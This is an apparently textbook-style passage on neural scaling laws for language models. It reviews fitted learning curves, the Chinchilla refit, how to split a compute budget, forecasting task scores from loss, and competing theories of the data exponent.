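For the driving results, the fitted curve with a floor has β = 0.40, but a straight line through the two ends of that curve on logarithmic scales has a slope of only 0.09. Extrapolating the line gives an estimate of about 7,000 more hours of driving to reduce the error by another 5%. The fit with a floor gives 273,000 hours, because only about 7% of the remaining error is still reducible for this network. The straight line therefore underestimates the benefit of more data early on, where the true curve is steep,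 and greatly overestimates it near the floor.

A larger driving network reached the same error as the original one with about 3,000 hours of training data instead of 8,192. The error at which the original network leveled off was therefore not the lowest the task allows.

Even fits with a floor can be too optimistic. Naumann and colleagues fitted their curves to training sets of up to 2,048 hours and forecast how much data would match the error they had measured at 8,192 hours:

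| Type of driving | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 4,793 hours | 8,192 hours |
| Lane keeping | 4,931 hours | 8,192 hours |
| Lane changes | 10,000 hours | 8,192 hours |
| Turns | 2,789 hours | 8,192 hours |

The curve is so flat here that a small error in the predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated amount of data. For all driving combined, the forecast of the distance error was probably off by only one or two percent.

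### The bend at the start of the curve

Extending a curve from very few examples can overestimate how much data is needed. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, used mostly one to five images per category to forecast the accuracy of image classifiers on full datasets. On logarithmic scales, error at first falls slowly along a bend, and only later follows a straight line. A power law fitted to the slow part predicts that progress will stay slow. In one of their examples, it estimated that reaching the target would take twelve times as many images as it did. Near the floor, by contrast, extending a straight line underestimates the number needed.

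They therefore fitted a curve in two pieces, a parabola that runs smoothly into a straight line. It is hard to tell from five early points where the parabola ends, so they trained a separate model on the learning curves of other datasets to predict this.

| Average error in forecast accuracy, 16 classification datasets | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single power law | 9.2 |
| Two pieces, with a predicted end of the bend | 5.8 |
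| Two pieces, with the best possible end of the bend | 3.8 |

The two-piece curve did better on 12 of the 16 datasets, and on 9 of 10 datasets for locating objects in images. It was clearly worse on a few, including one of bird species. For most datasets, adding a floor to the single power law did not improve it, presumably because such small samples contain almost no information about the floor.

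Buying data in stages can limit the effect of a bad forecast. Jain and colleagues bought only as much data as the uncertainty of the fit justified, then retrained the model and refitted the curve. In the example where the power law overestimated the number of images needed by a factor of twelve, this process took two rounds and ended with 1.2 times the required number.

### Several curves can fit equally well

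A small fitting error doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast, because very different curves can fit the same points almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted four published sets of training runs with a formula that has an error floor and separate exponents for network size and data. The usual fitting procedure starts a computer search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other curves that matched each set of runs at least as well as that result, and extended them to 300 times the largest amount of computation in those runs. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same error differed by factors of 14 to 146.

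Part of the disagreement came from the search, which found curves with fitting errors 2% to 180% higher than the best fit's. A better search doesn't remove all of the disagreement, because on artificial data, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the full range of forecasts from near-best fits, meaning curves that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the floor, multipliers and exponents into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error that any curve in each box could have, and discards the boxes where that error is too high for a near-best fit. The remaining boxes give guaranteed limits on what a near-best curve can predict. These limits apply only to curves of the chosen formula, so they may be wrong if the real curve bends in a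 way the formula can't describe.

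## Measured curves for large language models

The formula behind the widely differing forecasts of Mlodozeniec and Frei comes from research on large language models. It has separate exponents for network size and data. Developers of these models divide one computing budget between size and data, so they need to know how much each lowers the error.

### Next-token loss and a formula for it

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average cross-entropy over many positions, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the right token typically gets a probability of about 14%. Loss depends on how the text is split into tokens, so we can only compare losses between models that use the same tokens and test text.

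Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model of fixed size, this is the familiar power law with data exponent β and a floor of E + A/N^α.

Hoffmann and colleagues derive the three terms from the usual decomposition of prediction error. E is the irreducible error, which remains because even a perfect predictor can't be sure of the next word. A/N^α is the approximation error of a model with N parameters, and B/D^β takes the place of estimation error.

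B/D^β is only loosely a measure of estimation error. Developers usually train on each token only once, so twice as many tokens also means more optimisation steps. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that such training never reaches the best fit to its data. B/D^β therefore includes optimisation error as well as estimation error, and the fitted curve can't separate them. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the term mostly reflects the number of steps, in which case reusing old text might provide some of the benefit of new text.

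Estimation error also normally depends on model size. In the road example it was m/n, where m was the number of bins, but the term B/D^β is the same for a model with one billion parameters as for one with a hundred billion. Finally, E is extrapolated far beyond the measured runs.

### How a compute budget splits

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

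With a fixed budget C, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term, A/N^α, by about α percent. It also leaves 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term, B/D^β, by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, so with 100 times as much compute, the model should be ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text. If β is larger than α, the model should grow faster than the data, because the data term shrinks faster than the model-size term.

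### Why two early studies disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best number of parameters grows with the compute budget C as C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the budget, the model should then have 5.4 times as many parameters but train on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers followed this guidance with models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter.

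Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal model size and number of training tokens both grow as powers of compute, with exponents close to 1/2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

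Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had erred by using one step-size schedule for training runs of every length. Later work found other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of their parameter counts. The embedding, a table that turns tokens into numbers, is a small share of a large model but half of one with 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's, and counted parameters his way, they got an exponent for N of 0.74 to 0.78.

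Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with real training runs and then changed the set-up step by step:

| Set-up on web text linked from Reddit | Exponent for the best N |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 |
| Computation in the output layer included | 0.70 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
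| Step-size decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and step size tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 |

Kaplan and colleagues first got 0.88, then corrected for batch size and got 0.73. Their warm-up, the initial period in which the step size rises, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models needed more text than they should have to get past it. The decay schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected accounts for only 0.03 of the difference, and the last row agrees with their result without any decay.

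### The refit of Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways, and the estimate from the formula didn't quite match the other two. To investigate, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure by reading off the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again.

| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
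|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. The numbers were so small that the search stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The same fault produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

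There was a second, smaller problem. The original paper prints β as 0.28, and rounding it from 0.2849 is enough to change the predictions noticeably. For Chinchilla itself, the coefficients give:

| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Original, β rounded | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data term B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Fall in loss from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
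| Data needed to halve the data term | 11.9 times | 11.4 times | 6.7 times |

The refit has a larger exponent than the original fit but a smaller gain from doubling the data, because its floor is higher and leaves less loss for data to remove. Under the refit, unlimited text would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.075 nats, compared with 0.142 under the original fit. The two estimates of the floor, E, differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than the refit's whole data term, so the possible gain from more text is much less certain than the standard error of β suggests.

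A floor also explains most of the gap between these exponents and the data exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues reported. Their formula for large models has no floor, so their exponent is the slope of the total loss, with no floor subtracted. For a very large model, the refit formula gives that same slope at about 4 billion tokens, which is well within the range they tested, 22 million to 23 billion. This is only a rough check, because the texts and tokens differ. If loss kept falling at Kaplan's exponent, halving it would take about 1,500 times as much data, but under the refit formula no amount of data would halve Chinchilla's loss.

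### Smaller models trained for longer

At Chinchilla's budget, the refit puts the best split at 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The unrounded original coefficients give 41 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter, though Besiroglu and colleagues put the original ratio at about 70. If the refit is right, following the original fit would raise the loss by only 0.003 nats, because the loss hardly changes near the best split.

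As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget, and many developers deliberately use far more because a small model takes less compute to run. By the refit, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters reaches the same loss with 2.6 times the text. Training it takes 30% more compute, but each later use takes about half as much. A model with a quarter of the parameters needs 21 times the text and five times the training compute. The refit also implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters can't reach Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text.

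Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, checked whether the formula holds for such models. They trained small models on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. The reducible loss fell as compute increased, with about the same slope at each ratio, as the formula implies. Using runs with 300 times less compute, they could predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

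### Newer fits and a coupled formula

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, are less satisfied with the formula. In Hoffmann's version, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for every size of model. Videau and colleagues estimated how the benefit of data changes with model size in Farseer, a large published set of training runs, and found that larger models gain more. They therefore added one exponent, k:

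L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. For a very large model, the size term vanishes and the data exponent is kβ.

| Training runs | Formula | k | E | Data exponent for a very large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, 302 runs | additive | 1 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Farseer, 302 runs | coupled | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Meta's own grid | additive | 1 | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| Meta's own grid | coupled | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.20 |

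The same runs give quite different data exponents, depending on the formula. Videau and colleagues don't believe the floor on the Farseer runs is close to zero. None of the runs gets near the floor, so a lower floor E with a slower decline fits about as well as a higher E with a faster one.

The extra exponent clearly improved predictions. Videau and colleagues fitted each formula to the Farseer runs that used less compute and predicted the 112 that used the most. The additive formula was off by 2.3% on average and the coupled one by 0.6%. A separate power law for each ratio of tokens to parameters, with its own floor, was off by 1.0%. On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 2.3% is 0.05 nats, two or three times the improvement Chinchilla would get from twice the data. On Hoffmann's original runs, though, k was much closer to 1 and the coupled formula was no more accurate than the additive one.

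*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also criticises the additive formula. Its experiments with small transformers favour one-dimensional fits, in which each model size has its own floor, multiplier and exponent. For sizes between those measured, the paper predicts the loss from N and D with a small neural network, which fits held-out runs significantly better than the additive formula. But a flexible regression has no exponents to interpret, and nothing constrains its predictions far outside the measured range, where developers most need them.

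The additive formula has trouble there as well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but that its forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens. Forecasts also depend on which runs are fitted. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, so the fit can hardly separate the data term from the size term. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), additive fits to runs with a single ratio explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan's formula explained 50%.

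The advice on how to split a budget has held up better than the exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and still reached the same guidance. This makes sense because the split depends on the ratio of α to β, and an error in the floor tends to shift both in the same direction. But in the coupled fits, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows on the Farseer runs and rises on Meta's. For diffusion language models, which fill in text in several passes instead of writing it token by token, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds similar exponents but recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for the same compute.

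### Different kinds of text

The choice of training text affects the fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumed that α and β are equal and got 0.353 for both on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. It notes that the best model for Gopher's budget has 73 billion parameters on C4 but only 40 billion on the text used for Chinchilla, an unfair comparison because the 40 billion comes from the faulty fit and the 73 billion from a different method. When Hoffmann and colleagues used one method throughout, the exponent for the best N was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on program code. These exponents depend only on the ratio of β to α, so β itself could still differ a good deal between prose and code.

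We can also train on one mixture and test on several kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2025) trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections, and tracked how the ratio between the losses on two kinds of test text changed with compute. If both losses are power laws in compute, their ratio is also a power law, and its exponent is the difference between their exponents.

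With more compute, the losses on exam questions in different subjects converged. For models trained on one of the collections, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions at the smallest compute budget, and about 3% higher with a hundred times the compute. For models trained on another collection, it was still about 12% higher. The losses on regional varieties of English didn't all converge. The gap to American English closed faster for countries with more English-speaking internet users, with a correlation of about 0.8, presumably because the training data contain more of their writing.

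These slopes are for compute, with model size and data growing together, so they are not values of β. The ratios also use total loss, so if two kinds of text have different floors, the ratio can change even when the reducible parts fall at the same rate.

### From loss to task performance

Users care whether a language model answers questions correctly, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that. If more data lowers the loss on each token of a ten-token answer by 0.017 nats, the chance of producing that exact answer rises by about 18%, for example from 20% to 24%. On multiple-choice questions, where only classification error counts, the score may not change.

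Forecasters usually go in two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to task error. For the second step, Gadre and colleagues used

task error = c − k·e^(−γL)

with c, k and γ fitted to smaller models. They predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, from runs with 20 times less compute. Single tasks were harder to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks from the same experiments individually. After they transformed the loss in this way, performance was close to a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, it jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

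The two results are compatible, because Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks for the fact that a small model already scored at least ten points above chance on them, and averaging smooths out the irregularities of single tasks. The 39% is not a general success rate for forecasts, because the models were small and many of the tasks were probably too hard for them to show a trend.

Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. The RedPajama models were better at answering questions about a passage when the models compared had the same loss on web pages, but the C4 models were better when they had the same loss on program code. Anyone who uses loss to choose between training sets can therefore get opposite answers from two reasonable test texts.

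Held and colleagues attribute much of the irregularity to how researchers pose the questions. When they scored only the letter of the right option on MMLU, compute explained 28% of the variation in loss. When they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer, compute explained 61%, and the highest accuracy hardly changed, from 82.0% to 81.3%. Using their own models, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy, and the curve also worked for models from other developers, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

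Some trends seem to be absent only because the models tested have too narrow a range of losses. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models with fairly similar losses showed no trend, but a trend appeared in another group whose losses were more spread out.

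## Experiments on what sets the slope for text

Fitted curves alone can't show what determines the data exponent β for language models, because several formulas describe the same training runs about equally well. In 2026, one group measured the statistics of text, another analysed the network's output layer, and a third trained on data much simpler than language. Their results put β at 0.14 to 0.19, 1/3 and about 0.5, respectively. At those values, halving the reducible loss would take roughly 40 to 140 times, eight times or four times as much text.

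### More text makes longer contexts usable

Distant words help to predict the next one, but only a little. If a story mentions a dog, the word "bark" stays slightly more likely for many sentences. A model can learn such a connection only if it stands out from chance in the training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turn this idea into a formula for β:

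1. Take pairs of tokens that are h places apart and measure how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The strength of this correlation falls with distance as h^(−b).
2. In a text of D tokens, the measured pair frequencies have a random error of order 1/√D. A correlation at distance h is therefore detectable only if h^(−b) is larger than about 1/√D.
3. It follows that the usable context is about D^(1/(2b)) tokens long.
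4. Let H(h) be the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous h tokens. It falls towards a floor as h grows, and the part above the floor is proportional to h^(−γ).
5. Putting the usable context into H(h) gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2b)).

The data exponent is therefore β = γ/(2b). (The paper uses the letter β for b.) This exponent is large when extra context helps a lot and when correlations fade slowly. With the values for simple stories, γ = 0.325 and b = 0.88, using a context ten times as long requires 58 times as much training text and cuts the reducible loss to 47% of its previous value.

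The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its usable context well. If that part of the learning has its own exponent δ, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2b). Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would learn too slowly within the context.

### Predictions for stories and encyclopedia articles

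Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a network from scratch on each amount of text, with at least eight passes over it, and checked whether larger networks would do better.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the gain with longer context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
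| b, from the fading of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured β, eight smallest training sets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the loss, by the prediction | 42 times | about 140 times |

The predictions agree with the measurements, and none of the formula's parameters were fitted to the learning curve. For WikiText, though, the uncertainty in b means that halving the error could take anywhere from 65 to 390 times as much data. On TinyStories, the measured exponent fell to between 0.149 and 0.175 when the fit included twelve training sets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the error to fall more slowly like this once the usable context approaches the longest context the network can read.

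A more detailed test measures the loss separately for each context length. Predictions from 50 previous tokens start to improve on predictions from 10 only when the training set is large enough to reveal correlations that far back. If the theory is right, the loss curves for all context lengths should coincide after we divide the amount of data by h^(2b) and multiply the loss by h^γ. The curves nearly coincided for GPT-2-style networks on both collections, and the match became visibly worse when b was outside its measured range. One exception was a LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories. Its curves coincided best with b at about 0.65, which would give a β of 0.25, but its learning curve was still compatible with a β of 0.185.

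The prediction depends partly on the networks. Nobody can measure H(h) by counting, because most sequences of ten tokens occur only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues used the losses of the networks trained on the most text to estimate it. Several architectures gave consistent values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But the WikiText value is based on only three points, and an engineer has to train at least one good model before using the formula.

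The experiments also covered a narrow range, with usable context reaching only a few tens of tokens. Current models read more than 100,000 tokens at a time and train on trillions. On WikiText, correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that β will change once the usable context exceeds that distance.

### What synthetic grammars add

Researchers can also generate artificial text from a grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols into longer sequences. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* varies how often each rule occurs. When some rules are much rarer than others, the rule frequencies determine the exponent for classification. For next-token prediction, they change only local details of the learning curve, not the overall exponent. Rare items or skills may therefore explain slow learning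 in some classification tasks but not in language models.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) uses random grammars to predict how next-token uncertainty falls with context length. Its curves fit most measurements well, but the uncertainty measured with the language models Qwen and Llama fell faster than a power law at short contexts. This matters for the formula γ/(2b) because Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ in that range.

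### How the output layer could fix the exponent at one third

Liu and Gore argue that statistics of this kind affect only the coefficient B, and that β is close to 1/3 for all current language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the 1/3 value in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. They start from the softmax, the last operation in a language model, which turns each token's score into a probability proportional to e^score.

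Suppose one token is nearly always right in a given context, and its score exceeds the runner-up's by g. The loss is then about ln(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.69 for a tie and 0.007 for a lead of 5. To give the right token a probability near 1, the network has to make its scores large. Let r be their overall scale:

1. As r grows, only contexts that were close to a tie still have a noticeable loss. Their share is proportional to 1/r, and so is the average loss.
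2. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to r, is proportional to 1/r².
3. Gradient descent moves in proportion to the gradient, so each step adds about 1/r² to r. After t steps, r is proportional to t^(1/3).
4. The loss therefore falls as t^(−1/3).

Each halving of the loss takes eight times as many steps, because the gradient shrinks faster than the loss. In pretraining with one pass over the text and batches of fixed size, the number of steps is proportional to the number of tokens, so β is also 1/3. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, from a separate group in Leipzig, also derives an exponent of 1/3 from the near-ties. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent in small models where the sharply peaked softmax is inside the network instead of at the output.

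The derivation depends on the right answers being sharply peaked distributions. When Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network on flatter distributions, its loss fell almost exponentially. With peaked distributions, the exponent settled near 1/3, and it stayed near 1/3 when they gave the data a power-law structure.

Liu and colleagues then tested the theory on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The reducible loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3. But the scale of the scores stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. They suggest that the weights were then changing direction instead of growing, but their derivation doesn't cover that case.

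### Refits with a fixed exponent

Liu and Gore fixed the data exponent at 1/3, refitted three sets of training runs, and checked what happened when they let the exponent vary:

| Runs | Left out of the fit | Exponent when free | Coefficient B when β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, eight models | first one or two saved copies of each | 0.31 to 0.37 | 2,178 ± 421 |
| Chinchilla, 245 runs | 10 with the least data | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1,084 ± 11 |
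| Farseer, 404 runs | 80 with the highest loss | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 918 ± 6 |

Pythia's B is twice Chinchilla's, so with β = 1/3, Pythia would need about eight times as many tokens to reach the same data term. Liu and Gore think Pythia's large, constant batches may be partly responsible. The comparison is rough because the models use different tokens and test texts.

These refits support an exponent of 1/3 less strongly than the small standard errors suggest. Liu and Gore left out a fifth of the Farseer runs because the theory applies only to well-trained models, and they chose the cutoff that gave the fixed-exponent fit the smallest errors. That choice makes a free fit to the remaining runs likely to give an exponent near 1/3. Videau and colleagues got smaller exponents from Farseer runs, with floors below 0.5 nats instead of Liu and Gore's 1.54, and the runs don't show which floor is right.

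The hypothesis also covers model size. Liu and Gore expect the loss to fall in inverse proportion to both a network's width and its depth, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for the number of parameters. The free fit to Farseer gave a close value, 0.30 ± 0.01, but the difference is more than three standard errors. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a width exponent that depends on how unequal the token frequencies are, so the exponent for model size may also depend on data statistics.

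If the exponents for model size and data are both 1/3, the reducible loss should fall with computation as C^(−1/6) when parameters and tokens grow together. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted an exponent of only 0.091 to runs with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, even though their formula includes a floor. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much computation with an exponent of 1/6, and about 2,000 times as much with 0.091.

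The step size may explain part of this gap. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the loss depends on the sum of all step sizes, not directly on the number of tokens. Bu and colleagues made the step size proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps in the run, so the sum grew only as the square root of the number of steps. If their batch size was fixed, the theory would predict an exponent of about 1/12, or 0.083. But underestimating the floor could also have produced the small exponent.

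### Steps or unique text

Liu and Gore conclude that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the amount of unique text does. They argue that new text helps mainly because each new batch comes with another training step, so developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing the same text, if the collection is large and varied enough.

Experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for small collections of text. They tuned the number of passes for each amount of text, trying 8 to 20 for most networks and up to 64 for some. If steps were the only limit, more passes would have kept lowering the loss. Instead, the best loss depended on how much unique text the network had.

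*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Gore's group, also separates steps from data. It compared seven training procedures on a one-layer network that saw fresh examples at every step. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the loss fell as t^(−1/3), as expected. With Adam, a standard procedure for language models that adjusts the step size for each weight, no single exponent described the curve. The part of the loss from scores being too small fell with an exponent of 0.48, while the part from weights pointing in slightly wrong directions fell with an exponent of only 0.08.

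Lee and colleagues then tried many step sizes and batch sizes to find the lowest loss possible with each amount of data. That loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 with both procedures. In their analysis, batch size and step size matter only in combination. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 16 gives 128 times as many steps on the same data, but no lower loss once the step size is tuned. The tuned loss in this model depends on the number of fresh examples. The model doesn't include reused examples, so it can't show how much another pass over the data would help.

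Lee and colleagues also describe how the data can change the exponent. In the one-layer model, the exponent is 1/3 when examples are spread evenly around the point where two answers tie, and the loss falls faster if close calls are rarer than that. In the classification theorems of Massart and Tsybakov, learning is also faster when borderline cases are rare. Researchers have also reported different slopes after filtering the training text, which would be hard to explain if the exponent never depended on the data.

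### Power laws from data that contain none

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data. Its simplest dataset uses a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, where all links are equally likely. Each training sequence is a walk that moves to a random neighbour at each step, and a two-layer transformer is trained to predict the next node. Each node has about 13 neighbours on average, so even a perfect predictor will usually be wrong. Neither the node frequencies nor the transitions follow a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

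The loss still followed a power law. With model size held fixed, the data exponent averaged 0.75, and the best exponential curve had a mean squared error about 24 times that of the power-law fit. With the amount of data held fixed, the exponent for model size averaged 1.03. (The paper's subscripts name the quantity held fixed, so its β_N is the data exponent and its α_D is the size exponent.) Making some links much more likely than others left the data exponent almost unchanged, at 0.74.

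A table that counts how often each node follows each other node would have a data exponent of 1. The transformers improved more slowly, so part of the curve's shape must come from the network or its training. Their exponent wasn't 1/3 either, even though these networks also end in a softmax. Liu and Gore could reply that 13 roughly equal options don't form a peaked distribution.

The result also doesn't contradict Cagnetta and colleagues. In a random walk, the next node depends only on the current one, so a longer context can't improve prediction and γ/(2b) has no meaning. The exponent of 0.75 corresponds to δ, the exponent for learning within the usable context. The result shows that power laws in the loss can arise without power laws in the data, but not that they arise this way for language.

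The next experiments move gradually from simple sequences towards real text. The simplest language data come from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it, and the intermediate datasets come from small transformers. Lower entropy in the table means context reveals more about the next token.

| Training text | Estimated entropy, nats | Size exponent, data held fixed | Data exponent, size held fixed |
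|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model of English | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

As the text becomes more complex, the size exponent falls by almost two thirds, while the data exponent stays near 0.5. Complexity therefore seems to reduce the benefit of extra parameters but not of extra data. The last drop in the size exponent is doubtful, though, because the networks for the bottom row had a longer context and a different rule for setting initial weights and step sizes. With the same set-up as the other rows, the size exponent for real text was about 0.5, the same as for the two-layer transformer's text.

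The data exponent hardly falls between bigrams and real text, whereas we would expect a clear fall if longer contexts slowed learning in the way Cagnetta and colleagues describe. But these networks had only two layers and processed at most 100 tokens at a time, and the fits gave each network its own floor. Whatever a small network can't learn from distant words becomes part of that floor and doesn't affect the exponent.

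### How much of the disagreement comes from the method

| | Cagnetta and colleagues | Liu and Gore | *On the origin of neural scaling laws* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exponent for text | 0.14 to 0.19 | 1/3 | about 0.5 |
| Floor in the fit | none | yes, with a separate term for model size | yes, one for each model size |
| Model size | large enough for the data | varies | fixed, two layers |
| Passes over the text | eight or more | about one | one |

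The floor could account for most of the gap between the two lower values. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales to the total loss, which includes the floor. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss of a very large model has an exponent of 0.37, but the slope of its total loss on the same scales is 0.21 at 100 million tokens and 0.13 at a billion. Both predicted exponents lie within that range. This comparison is rough because the texts and tokens differ and the formula was fitted mainly to larger datasets.

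Their theory could still hold after such a correction. They also measured γ without subtracting a floor, and the formula works as long as we treat both curves the same way. With a floor in the fit, γ would have to rise to about 0.59 for TinyStories and 0.63 for WikiText to give a β of 1/3. In that case, longer usable contexts could still explain why the loss falls, and the exponent of the reducible loss would be 1/3 for these texts but not for all texts.

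Keeping the model size fixed probably explains part of the higher value. The exponents near 0.5 come from networks of fixed size, and such networks also had steeper curves in the translation experiments of Hestness and colleagues. A developer can't use these exponents to predict how fast the loss will fall if the network grows too. Even with Chinchilla's much larger models, fitting each size separately gives exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

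Liu and Gore offer another explanation for the low values. Early in training, a model's predictions are still fairly flat, so the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later, the softmax determines it because the predictions have become peaked. This may be right, but Cagnetta and colleagues trained each network to its best loss on a small dataset and didn't measure the early part of long runs. Their results could therefore describe learning from little text, which may differ from the start of learning from a lot of it.

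### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Artificial grammars allow a direct test because researchers can adjust γ and b separately. For example, the language-statistics formula predicts a β of 0.5 for a grammar with γ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and a β of 0.1 for one with γ = 0.2 and b = 1. Halving the reducible loss would then take four times as much text for the first grammar and about 1,000 times as much for the second. If the softmax fixes the exponent, halving the loss should take eight times as much text for both.

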